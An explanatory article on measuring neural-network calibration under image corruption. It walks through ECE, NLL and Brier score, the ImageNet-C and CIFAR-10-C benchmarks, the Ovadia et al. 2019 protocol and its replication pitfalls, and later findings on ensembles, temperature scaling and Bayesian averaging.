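# Measuring calibration under image corruption: the Ovadia et al. protocol and its later versions

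## What is calibration, and how are corrupted test images made?

A neural-network image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, such as "frog" or "truck", and attaches a probability to each answer. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match the share of answers that are correct. It matters to anyone who acts on a classifier's output. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network gives a detection a low probability, and a doctor should review an automated diagnosis that has a low probability. Both safeguards fail if the network gives high probabilities to its mistakes.

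A model that is well calibrated on clean test images can be poorly calibrated on blurred or noisy ones. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado et al., 2019) measured how much calibration deteriorates for a range of methods. Later papers often report one number, the calibration error averaged over types of corruption at a fixed strength. That number depends on the definition of calibration error and on the set of corrupted images.

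### Confidence and calibration

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities sum to one. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence, here 0.67.

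Take 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 80%. If the classifier is calibrated, about 80 of them are correct. If only 60 are correct, the classifier is overconfident at this level, by 20 percentage points. If 95 are correct, it is underconfident by 15. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1,

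where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true class and P̂ the confidence. In words: among all predictions made with confidence p, a share p is correct. The condition applies to groups of predictions. A single prediction is right or wrong, and nobody can tell from it alone whether 80% was the proper figure.

Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, considers overconfidence worse than underconfidence because it creates a false sense of security. The same classifier can have both faults, for instance if it is underconfident when its confidence is low and overconfident when its confidence is high. Stricter notions of calibration cover the probabilities of all classes, not only the largest. The literature on corrupted images mostly uses the weaker notion given here.

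### The expected calibration error

Confidence is a continuous quantity, so hardly any two predictions share exactly the same value, and one cannot compute an accuracy for each. The usual way round this is to sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare accuracy with average confidence inside each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by how many predictions fall into each bin:

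ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, n is the total number of predictions, accₘ is the share of predictions in the bin that are correct, and confₘ is the average confidence of all predictions in the bin. An invented example with 100 predictions and three equal-width bins shows the arithmetic.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
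|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 10 | 0.30 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 0.55 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 60 | 0.90 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.01 + 0.015 + 0.12 = 0.145, or 14.5%. Most of it comes from the top bin, which holds most of the predictions and has the largest gap. The lowest bin is underconfident and the other two are overconfident, but ECE uses absolute gaps, so these errors don't cancel. Comparing overall accuracy (61%) with average confidence (73.5%) is cruder and would give only 12.5 points.

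Real evaluations use more bins. Guo and colleagues used 15, and the choice affects the result somewhat because the ECE is estimated from a finite sample. With 15 bins, they found an ECE of 16.5% for a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, compared with 4.9% for LeNet, a much smaller and less accurate network. Their proposed explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly every training image correctly, further training can still lower the training loss by raising confidence, without a matching rise in test accuracy.

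Their conclusion that modern networks are poorly calibrated applies to the networks of 2017. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that the newest image models at the time were among the best calibrated, notably those without convolutions, the sliding filters used in older image networks.

### Proper scoring rules, and why ECE is not one

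A classifier can have an ECE of zero and still be useless. The test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, contains equally many pictures of each class. A classifier that gives every class a probability of 10% for every picture is right 10% of the time, which matches its confidence, so its calibration is perfect. Valdenegro-Toro describes a subtler case, in which a classifier that does better than chance reports its overall accuracy as its confidence on every picture. Its ECE is also zero, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish correct answers from mistakes.

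A proper scoring rule avoids this problem. It is a score for predicted probabilities whose expected value is best only when the prediction equals the true probabilities. ECE is not a proper scoring rule, because the uninformative classifier above does as well on it as one that outputs the true probabilities for each picture. Papers on calibration commonly report two scores that are proper.

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier assigned to the true label, averaged over the test pictures. A probability of 0.8 on the true label gives a loss of 0.22, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, and one of 0.0001 gives 9.2. A few confident mistakes can therefore dominate the average, and Ovadia and colleagues list this emphasis on very small probabilities as a drawback.

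The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label, with the label written as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it is 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14 if the first class is correct, and 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.81 = 1.34 if the third is correct. Lower is better, and the maximum is 2. Some definitions, including the one Ovadia and colleagues print, divide the sum by the number of classes. This would cap the score at 0.2 for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Their CIFAR-10 tables contain values above 0.7, so the published figures must be undivided sums.

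Suppose the earlier example has two classes, and the predicted class is correct 60% of the time. A classifier that assigns that class a probability of 80% has an expected Brier score of 0.56 and an expected NLL of 0.78. Assigning 60% lowers these to 0.48 and 0.67, and no other probability gives a lower expected value for either score.

Why, then, report the ECE at all? The reason is that a proper score mixes calibration with other merits. The Brier score splits into three terms:

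Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty depends only on how mixed the labels in the test set are. Resolution measures how far the predictions depart from the overall class frequencies in an informative way. Reliability measures calibration error and is zero for a calibrated classifier. The classifier that always assigns 10% to every class on CIFAR-10 has zero resolution and zero reliability error, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty term, 0.90.

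High accuracy can thus hide bad calibration, as *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) points out. Suppose that on a two-class task, one classifier always states 100% confidence and is right 95% of the time, while another always states 70% and is right 70% of the time. The overconfident classifier has the better Brier score (0.10 against 0.42), but the calibrated one has the better ECE (0% against 5%). The calibrated classifier also has the better NLL, because a single mistake at 100% confidence makes NLL infinite. A paper that reports only one of these measures therefore omits important information.

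### Methods for improving confidence

Temperature scaling corrects a trained network's confidence by dividing all the logits by one number T, the temperature. Guo and colleagues choose T to minimise the NLL on held-out pictures. With T = 2, the logits 2, 1 and 0 from above give probabilities of 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, so confidence falls from 0.67 to 0.51. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 110-layer residual network from 4.6% to 0.8%. The method assumes that the held-out and test pictures come from the same source, which is not true when the test images are corrupted.

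A deep ensemble is several networks with the same design, trained separately from different random starting weights. At test time, the ensemble averages their predicted probabilities. The average is flatter when the networks disagree. If one gives 0.9 to "cat" and another gives 0.9 to "dog", neither class ends up much above 0.5. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) trains every member on the full training set and recommends five members by default, which takes roughly five times the computation of a single network.

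Monte Carlo dropout gets similar variety from one network. Dropout randomly switches off units of the network at each training step to prevent overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave dropout on at test time, run each picture through the network many times and average the results. They interpret this as an approximation to Bayesian inference, which would average over all plausible settings of the weights.

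Variational inference is a more direct way to pursue the same Bayesian aim. It replaces each fixed weight in the network with a probability distribution. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) describes one such method, called Bayes by Backprop. Training adjusts the distributions to fit the labels while keeping them close to a prior chosen in advance. To make a prediction, one draws several sets of weights and averages the network's outputs.

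### How ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C came about

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced the corrupted images in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They digitally altered the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, to imitate common problems with cameras, weather and image files. The main benchmark has 15 corruption types in four families. Each family also has one extra type, reserved for a different purpose.

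| Family | Main corruption types | Extra type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Most corruption types have a physical counterpart. Gaussian noise appears in low light, bit errors can cause impulse noise, a moving camera can cause motion blur, and spatter imitates rain or mud on the lens. The families are more a convenience than a natural division. Brightness counts as weather here because it varies with daylight, but *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) lists it as digital. Averages by family can therefore differ between papers depending on where each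 one places brightness.

Every corruption type comes at five intensities, so the main benchmark contains 75 altered versions of each image, or 3.75 million pictures. Intensity 1 can be barely noticeable, while intensity 5 can nearly obliterate the object. The scale ranks strengths only within a type, and Hendrycks and Dietterich note that fog often hides an object more than a change of brightness does. Where they could, they also varied the corruption within each intensity, so each foggy picture has its own fog cloud. Because the pictures are saved as JPEGs, they all also have slight compression damage.

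CIFAR-10-C applies the same idea to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which are only 32 by 32 pixels. People usually count all 19 corruption types as part of this set. The 2019 study used 16 of them on both datasets.

Users of the benchmark should also train on clean images and not on the test corruptions. They may train with other distortions, such as uniform noise, and with routine manipulations such as cropping and mirroring. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions, and researchers who do so should state it clearly. They want to measure how a classifier handles corruptions it was not trained on, and earlier experiments had shown that training on one kind of blur does not help with other kinds. The four extra types let researchers tune their methods on corrupted images without using the 15 main types.

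A corrupted picture keeps the original's label, so a frog behind simulated snow is still labelled a frog. This makes the benchmark a case of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes between training and testing but the relation between inputs and correct labels does not. Wang and colleagues contrast it with label shift, where the proportions of the classes change, and with concept shift, where the relation between pictures and labels changes. The description is only approximate for the strongest corruptions, which can remove so much detail that the pixels no longer determine the label. The benchmark still scores the classifier against the original label in these cases.

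Because the labels stay fixed, researchers can compute accuracy, ECE, NLL and Brier score on corrupted images just as they do on clean ones. Every corrupted image has a clean original, so any change in these metrics comes from the corruption and not from a different choice of images. A classifier can stay calibrated as its accuracy falls if its confidence falls too. For example, if fog lowers accuracy from 90% to 50%, average confidence must also drop to 50%. If it only drops to 85%, the ECE is at least 35%.

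## What exactly did Ovadia and colleagues measure?

Ovadia and colleagues wanted to know whether a network's confidence falls along with its accuracy as its input gets worse. For images, they trained classifiers on clean pictures, compared seven ways of producing probabilities, and scored each method on 80 corrupted copies of the test set. The study also covers handwritten digits, news text, advertising clicks and genetic sequences.

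### Why they tested under shift

Anyone with enough labelled examples from the setting where a model will run can measure its calibration there and correct it. But the data often change after deployment, and nobody has labels for the new data yet. Ovadia and colleagues give the example of online services, whose data vary with the time of day, the season and popular trends. In a January 2020 blog post, they add the example of networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks' accuracy varied widely when researchers tried them on data from new hospitals, partly because the images had been taken and processed in subtly different ways.

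Another reason for testing under shift was that temperature scaling and similar corrections can fail under even a mild shift, which a comparison on clean images alone would not reveal. Ovadia and colleagues suggest that evaluating uncertainty is most meaningful under shift, and they knew of no earlier comprehensive comparison of methods in that setting.

They also say that as corruption lowers accuracy, the model's uncertainty should ideally rise to match, so that the ECE stays as constant as possible. A user could then still treat the probabilities as roughly accurate and, for instance, send every low-confidence picture to a human.

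This criterion does not measure whether accuracy stays high, which is one reason to read the ECE alongside accuracy, Brier score and NLL, as Ovadia et al. do. It also assumes the model is well calibrated to begin with, because a model with a constant ECE of 20% would be poorly calibrated throughout.

### Networks and methods

Ovadia and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 classifier on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training set) and a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet for 90. Both are residual networks, in which short groups of layers add their output to their input, and the number in each name is the number of layers. The only changes to the training images were routine mirroring and random cropping.

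The table uses the paper's names for the methods. "Vanilla" is the ordinary network, "SVI" stands for stochastic variational inference, and "LL" stands for "last layer".

| Method | Source of the probabilities | Computation per test picture |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Softmax output of one network | 1 pass |
| Temp scaling | Vanilla network with its logits divided by a fitted temperature | 1 pass |
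| Ensembles | Average of 10 vanilla networks from different random starts | 10 passes |
| Dropout | Average over random deletions of units throughout the network | 128 passes |
| LL-Dropout | The same, with deletions only just before the last layer | 1 pass, with the last layer repeated 128 times |
| SVI | Average over random draws of the weights (CIFAR-10 only) | 128 passes |
| LL-SVI | The same, with random weights only in the last layer | 1 pass, with the last layer repeated 128 times |

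All seven methods model only the probability of a label given an image. Ovadia and colleagues left out methods that also model the images, and methods with a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs. Some of those detectors need examples of unfamiliar data during training, which would make the comparison unfair. The seven methods make the same assumptions about the data and, in principle, differ only in how they quantify uncertainty.

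SVI is an exception on CIFAR-10 because Ovadia and colleagues had to change the network to make it work. They gave random weights to only one layer in each residual group, removed batch normalisation (a step that rescales the signals between layers) and used a different activation function. A difference between SVI and the other methods could come from these changes as well as from the Bayesian treatment of the weights. They report no ImageNet results for full SVI, which they found difficult to get working on large datasets.

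Comparing an ensemble with a single network may be unfair, because ten networks have ten times as many weights as one. To check whether size alone explained the ensembles' results, Ovadia and colleagues also trained vanilla and dropout networks on CIFAR-10 with twice as many filters per layer. The larger networks were no better calibrated.

### Tuning on clean images

A network's calibration depends partly on settings such as the learning rate, so the way Ovadia and colleagues chose these settings affected their results. On CIFAR-10 they searched automatically over the learning rate, batch size and dropout rate, and kept the settings with the highest log-likelihood (the lowest NLL) on 10,000 clean images held out from training. They preferred log-likelihood to accuracy because it is a proper scoring rule. This probably made the vanilla baseline less overconfident than tuning for accuracy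 would have.

Ovadia and colleagues skipped this search for ImageNet, although their appendix still lists a held-out set of 125,000 pictures. That set can't be ImageNet's official validation set, which has only 50,000 pictures and supplies the originals for ImageNet-C. "Validation" can therefore mean either the pictures they held out themselves or the official set they tested on.

Temperature scaling also used clean held-out data. The code in Google Research's *calibration_lib.py* fits the temperature by maximum likelihood, as Guo and colleagues did. The test measures how well a temperature fitted on clean images works on corrupted ones. A replication that fits a new temperature for each corruption type or intensity would instead measure how much a single temperature could improve calibration if labelled corrupted images were available.

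### The 80 test sets, and which corruptions they contain

Ovadia and colleagues used 16 corruption types at five intensities each, which makes 80 corrupted test sets. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so each trained model makes 800,000 predictions across these sets. For ImageNet, the total is 4 million.

Ovadia and colleagues used 16 corruption types, which matches neither the 15 main types in Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark nor the full 19 with the four extra ones. They illustrate the 16 with sample pictures in the appendix but don't list them in the text. The code that Google Research published for the study lists 17 permitted names, one more than the paper used, and leaves out snow and motion blur. One entry, "static_compression", matches no name in the original benchmark, but it is presumably JPEG compression, because it sits where that would come in the alphabetical order.

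If all 16 types come from this list, the study leaves out at least two of the 15 main types and includes at least three of the four extra types. The study certainly includes Gaussian blur, an extra type, because Ovadia and colleagues show separate results for it. However, the code has a 2024 copyright notice, so the list may have changed since 2019.

Software packaging may explain the gaps. The first release of ImageNet-C packaged for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lacked some of the corruptions. A later release added them and corrected the order in which the software crops and resizes pictures. The release note doesn't list the missing types, so the connection with the 2019 study is only a guess. Still, two people who load "ImageNet-C" from different releases may be testing on slightly different pictures.

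For a replication, it matters which corruption types a paper uses, not just how many. A later paper that uses the 15 main types has probably dropped three or four from the 2019 set and added two or three, even though the totals differ by only one.

### Box plots over types, and quartiles over everything

The main figure shows accuracy and ECE as box plots, with one box for each method at each intensity. Each ECE box plot summarizes 16 values, one for each corruption type. The box runs from the first quartile to the third, so about eight values lie inside it, four below and four above. The error bars extend to the lowest and highest values, each from a single corruption type. Appendix figures show the Brier score and its components in the same way.

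Ovadia and colleagues therefore mainly summarize their results as a distribution over corruption types rather than a mean. The caption mentions a mean only for the clean test set, which has no corruption types to compare. Later papers often report mean ECE at a fixed intensity, which is the average of the same 16 values shown in the box plot. Papers that attribute this number to Ovadia and colleagues are right about the test sets and the separate calculation for each type, but the averaging was added later.

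Box plots don't show which corruption type produced each value, so a reader can't tell whether the worst type for ensembles is also the worst for dropout. They also don't pair the methods' results by type, which can hide a consistent difference. If one method's ECE were one percentage point lower than another's on all 16 types, but each method's values ranged from about 2% to 30%, the two boxes would overlap almost entirely.

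The appendix tables pool all intensities, whereas each box in the main figure covers only one. For each method and metric, the tables give the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles over all 80 corrupted test sets. On CIFAR-10, for example, the vanilla network's ECE has quartiles of 0.057, 0.127 and 0.288. That spread reflects both how much the corruption types differ and how much ECE rises from intensity 1 to intensity 5. Readers can't calculate the mean or median ECE at intensity 5 from these tables.

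A few figures show Gaussian blur alone instead of summarizing across corruption types. One set uses intensity 3 and plots the accuracy of predictions with at least a given confidence. This is close to how someone might use a classifier in practice, but the curves cover only one of the 16 corruptions, which Hendrycks and Dietterich had left out of their main benchmark.

The spread in each box comes from differences between corruptions and shows little about how much results vary between training runs. For CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues released predictions from five independently trained models per method, so others can measure that variation. The ImageNet files contain only one set of predictions per method, so a small gap between two methods could be partly due to random initialization.

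### Details that trip up a replication

The ECE is the hardest figure to reproduce exactly, because the paper doesn't specify the number or kind of bins. Ovadia and colleagues note that if the bin edges are quantiles of the predicted probabilities, every bin holds about the same number of predictions and the estimation error is roughly constant, but they don't say they used such bins. The usual alternative is bins of equal width, as in the worked example earlier.

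The choice of bins can change the ECE. Suppose 50 predictions have a confidence of 92% and 41 of them are correct, while another 50 have a confidence of 98% and all are correct. Ten equal-width bins would put all 100 in the top bin, where average confidence is 95% and accuracy is 91%, for an ECE of 4%. Quantile bins could separate the two groups, whose gaps of 10 and 2 points give an ECE of 6%. The best way to find the original setting is probably to recompute the ECE from the released CIFAR-10 predictions with various bins and see which version matches the published quartiles.

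The printed definition of the bins also contains a slip. It sorts each prediction by the probability of the true label, whereas the standard definition uses the probability of the predicted class. For example, a two-class classifier that gives its predicted class a probability of 80% on each of 100 pictures, and gets 80 right, is calibrated and has an ECE of zero. Under the printed rule, the 80 correct predictions go into the bin around 0.8, where accuracy is 100% and the gap is 20 points. The 20 mistakes go into the bin around 0.2, because that is the probability of the true label. Accuracy there is zero but average confidence is still 80%, so the gap is 80 points. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the predictions gives an ECE of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

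Ovadia and colleagues almost certainly computed the standard version. Their formula for average confidence uses the predicted class, and values as low as 0.021 in the CIFAR-10 table would be very hard to reach under the printed rule.

The printed Brier formula divides by the number of classes, but the reported CIFAR-10 scores are too large to have been divided this way. So are the ImageNet scores. With 1,000 classes, the divided score could never exceed 0.002, yet the table has medians between 0.667 and 0.766. Code that follows the printed formula will produce scores ten times too small on CIFAR-10 and a thousand times too small on ImageNet, though rankings within a dataset won't change. The final version in the conference proceedings has the same Brier and ECE formulas.

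In the CIFAR-10 table, the labels for the 25th and 75th percentiles of NLL are swapped. The table gives the vanilla network 2.356 at the 25th percentile, 1.120 at the 50th and 0.578 at the 75th, but a 25th percentile can't be larger than a 75th. Someone probably took the quartiles of the log-likelihood, which is negative, and changed the sign afterwards. The ImageNet rows are in the right order, so a script that reads both tables has to treat them differently.

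Ovadia and colleagues rounded every probability below one in a million down to zero in the ImageNet predictions they released, to make the files compress better. If a picture's true label has one of these zeros, the picture's NLL is infinite, and so is the average. Replacing the zeros with one in a million caps the loss at 13.8 per picture, but the real loss on the affected pictures was higher, so the recomputed NLL is slightly too low. The rounding barely affects the ECE and the Brier score.

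## What did the study find, and have its findings held?

Ovadia and colleagues found that accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as corruption grew stronger, and that deep ensembles deteriorated least. Later work has mostly confirmed that ensembles beat single networks of the same design. It has also shown that a better single network can match an ensemble, and that some newer networks become better calibrated as corruption increases.

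### Calibration error on the corrupted images

The table gives the quartiles of the ECE over all 80 corrupted test sets. The high values come mostly from the stronger intensities.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 25th | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th | ImageNet, 25th | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temp scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
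| Ensembles | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| LL-Dropout | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| SVI | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | – |
| LL-SVI | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.065 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

On ImageNet the ensembles are the best calibrated by a wide margin, with a median ECE of 0.032, against 0.072 for temperature scaling and 0.102 for the vanilla network. Even their 75th percentile (0.053) is below the vanilla network's 25th (0.057).

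On CIFAR-10, the ranking of methods by ECE changes with the severity of the corruption, and the advantage of ensembles comes from the badly corrupted images. Dropout has a lower ECE than ensembles at the 25th percentile (0.021 against 0.031) and a barely lower one at the median (0.034 against 0.037), but a much higher one at the 75th percentile (0.174 against 0.110). Temperature scaling and SVI also do slightly better than ensembles at the 25th percentile.

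Averaging may explain this pattern. An ensemble's confidence can't exceed the average confidence of its members, and its accuracy is usually a little higher than theirs. Both effects reduce overconfidence, which improves calibration when the members are badly overconfident but can leave the ensemble underconfident when they are nearly calibrated. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so the published quartiles don't show whether this happened.

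Ensembles have a clearer advantage on Brier score, with a median of 0.299 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.349 for dropout and 0.425 for the vanilla network. On ImageNet, dropout has less than half the vanilla network's median ECE but a worse median Brier score (0.754 versus 0.733), so its probabilities must have been less informative about the labels.

Two of the paper's summary statements do not hold across all its tables. Ovadia and colleagues write that dropout consistently outperformed temperature scaling, but on ImageNet dropout has the worse Brier score at all three quartiles. They also write that last-layer dropout did worse than the vanilla network on shifted data. That is true of ECE on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet last-layer dropout has a better ECE and Brier score.

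### Why a temperature fitted on clean images fails

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling cuts the vanilla network's ECE by about 61% at both the 25th percentile and the median, but by only 38% at the 75th percentile. On ImageNet, the reduction is 46% at the 25th percentile, 29% at the median and 21% at the 75th. Temperature scaling still helps on heavily corrupted images, but much less than on mildly corrupted ones.

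A single temperature can correct only one degree of overconfidence. For example, a hypothetical two-class classifier might have logits that differ by 3 on a typical clean picture, which gives a confidence of 95%. If 88% of its answers are correct, a temperature of 1.5 lowers its confidence to match. If fog then shrinks the difference between the logits to 2 and lowers accuracy to 60%, raw confidence is 88% and scaled confidence is 79%, which is still 19 points too high. Closing that gap would take a temperature of about 5, and fitting it would require labelled foggy pictures.

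Minderer and colleagues found the best temperature for each model at each corruption intensity in ImageNet-C. For most models, it was slightly above 1 on clean images and rose as the corruption got stronger.

Scaling can do harm if a network starts out underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer image networks (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) with three older ones on ImageNet-C, averaging over all 19 corruption types. The newer networks were underconfident on clean images. ConvNeXt, for example, had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094, while a Vision Transformer had 81.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.038. As corruption intensity increased, ECE rose for the older networks but fell for the newer ones.

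This fall in calibration error can happen even when confidence drops too little under corruption. For example, a network might have 86% accuracy and 77% confidence on clean images. If corruption lowers these to 70% and 68%, accuracy has fallen by 16 points and confidence by only 9, but the gap has shrunk from 9 points to 2 because the network was underconfident to begin with.

When a network is underconfident on clean images, temperature scaling uses a temperature below 1 to raise its confidence, which leaves it overconfident on corrupted images. For EVA, Hekler and colleagues found that scaling raised the ECE by 0.018 at corruption intensity 4 and by 0.034 at intensity 5.

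Minderer and colleagues had already seen one underconfident model family in 2021, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent. It was the only family in their study trained with label smoothing, which makes the training labels slightly less certain. Its ECE also fell under corruption, but after temperature scaling on clean images it rose with corruption intensity, as it did for every other family. The 2019 finding that calibration always gets worse under corruption therefore needs an exception for underconfident networks. The underlying tendency for accuracy to fall faster than confidence has held up better.

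### Ensembles and larger single networks

Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks per ensemble, but fewer would have been enough. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian blur, the ensembles' Brier scores kept improving up to 50 members, but most of the gain came from the first five. Dropout and SVI also gained little beyond five random samples per image, far fewer than the 128 used in the main comparison. For the last-layer methods, the number of samples made almost no difference.

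The double-width networks were no better calibrated than the ordinary ones, though they had nearly as many weights as a five-member ensemble. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the weights, because the number of weights in a convolutional layer is proportional to its input channels times its output channels, and both double. The extra weights also didn't improve accuracy at medium and high corruption intensities.

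This control shows that widening a ResNet-20 isn't enough to match an ensemble. It leaves open whether another single network could, because the wide networks never reached the ensembles' accuracy. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) compared single networks with ensembles at equal performance in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* They collected 137 CIFAR-10 classifiers and 78 ImageNet classifiers, built ensembles of four networks, and plotted each model's performance on clean images against its performance on shifted ones.

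When single networks' accuracy on shifted pictures was plotted against their accuracy on clean ones, the points fell close to a straight line, so clean accuracy largely predicted shifted accuracy. Ensembles fell on the same line, which means an ensemble was about as accurate under shift as one would expect of a single network with the same clean accuracy. The same was true of the Brier score and NLL, and ensembles were no better calibrated under shift than single networks with similar calibration on clean pictures. The shifted pictures in the main comparisons came from CINIC-10, which has the same classes as CIFAR-10 but uses shrunken ImageNet pictures, and ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set for ImageNet. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C served as supplementary tests.

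In one matched pair, an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single wider network had about the same Brier score, both on clean CIFAR-10 pictures (0.084) and on a newly collected test set (0.210). They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same pictures, with a correlation between their improvements of 0.81 on the clean pictures and 0.76 on the new ones.

None of this undermines the ensemble's advantage over its own members, which for the Brier score is a matter of arithmetic:

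Brier score of the ensemble = average Brier score of the members − variance of their predictions

Suppose two members of a two-class ensemble give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the picture shows a cat. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 1.62, which average 0.82. The ensemble averages their predictions, giving 0.5 to each class, and scores 0.50. The difference of 0.32 is the variance of the predictions summed over the two classes. Because variance can't be negative, an ensemble's Brier score is never worse than the average of its members' scores. This isn't true of ECE, since averaging can turn calibrated members into an underconfident ensemble.

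Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, partly because it can be hard to train a single network that performs as well. But they dispute that ensembles offer a special kind of robustness. On their evidence, the choice between an ensemble and a single network that matches it depends on the resources needed to train and run each.

### Digits, news text, ad clicks and DNA

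The 2019 study's other tasks mostly favour ensembles too, but two don't follow the ranking found on images. The first is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Ovadia and colleagues trained LeNet on it, then rotated the test digits or slid them sideways by increasing amounts. SVI had the lowest accuracy on the unaltered digits but by far the best Brier score under strong shift. It was less confident in general and less often wrong with high confidence. On CIFAR-10, though, its median Brier score was worse than those of ensembles and dropout. Ovadia and colleagues warn that the ranking on MNIST doesn't reflect the ranking elsewhere.

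The study also tested the methods on 37 million online advertisements from the company Criteo, where the task is to predict whether a user clicks. To simulate change over time, the researchers replaced each categorical entry with a random token at a set probability, and raised that probability to make the shift stronger. Ensembles had the best Brier score at most strengths, but dropout overtook them once the probability passed 60%. Dropout also had the lowest median ECE (0.085), while ensembles (0.100) did no better than the vanilla network (0.097).

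Temperature scaling worsened calibration on the ad data, with a median ECE of 0.113, and also gave a worse Brier score than the vanilla network. The network may have been slightly underconfident on the original data, so that the fitted temperature raised its confidence.

SVI failed outright, with a Brier score of 0.512 and an ECE of 0.254 at all three quartiles. Users clicked on about a quarter of the ads, so a network that always predicted "no click" with near certainty would get almost exactly these scores, however many tokens the researchers scrambled.

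Unlike corrupted images, the unfamiliar examples in the text and DNA tasks belong to none of the classes the network was trained on. Every answer to them is therefore wrong, and the best a classifier can do is give low confidence. For text, Ovadia and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to sort posts from ten internet discussion groups, then added posts from ten other groups or sentences from an unrelated collection. Ensembles gave the best trade-off between confidence and accuracy. The two last-layer methods did worse than the vanilla network and made more confident mistakes.

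For DNA, the researchers trained on sequences from ten classes of bacteria and added sequences from 60 others at test time. Ensembles again came first, followed by dropout, then temperature scaling. Even for the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions made with at least 90% confidence were correct. That figure depends on the share of unfamiliar sequences, so it isn't comparable with the results on corrupted images, where every image has a correct label.

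### Bayesian averaging on corrupted images

SVI did well on digits, but it only approximates Bayesian averaging, and a closer approximation can be less accurate than ordinary training on corrupted pictures. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a very slow sampling method that comes much closer to the true Bayesian average. On clean CIFAR-10 pictures, a ResNet-20 averaged in this way beat an ordinarily trained one by more than 5 percentage points. On the most heavily pixelated pictures, its accuracy was 44%, against 69% for ordinary training.

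Their explanation starts with pixels that never vary in the training set. The corners of MNIST pictures are always black, which the network receives as zero. The weights on those pixels don't affect the training predictions, so the data don't constrain them. Bayesian sampling draws these weights at random from the prior, while ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes them towards zero. If noise brightens the corners of a test picture, it has little effect on the ordinary network, but the Bayesian one multiplies it by random weights and passes the result on. The same happens with any combination of pixels that is constant across the training pictures, even if each pixel varies.

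How well Bayesian networks perform depends heavily on the type of corruption. On corrupted digits, Izmailov and colleagues found that they were most competitive when the digits were rotated, moved, scaled or sheared. With fog or a change in brightness, one Bayesian convolutional network did no better than guessing, while an ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. The 2019 study tested its MNIST classifiers only on rotated and moved digits, so SVI may have ranked first there partly because of the kind of shift. However, SVI is a different approximation, and rough approximations often avoid the problem with constant pixels.

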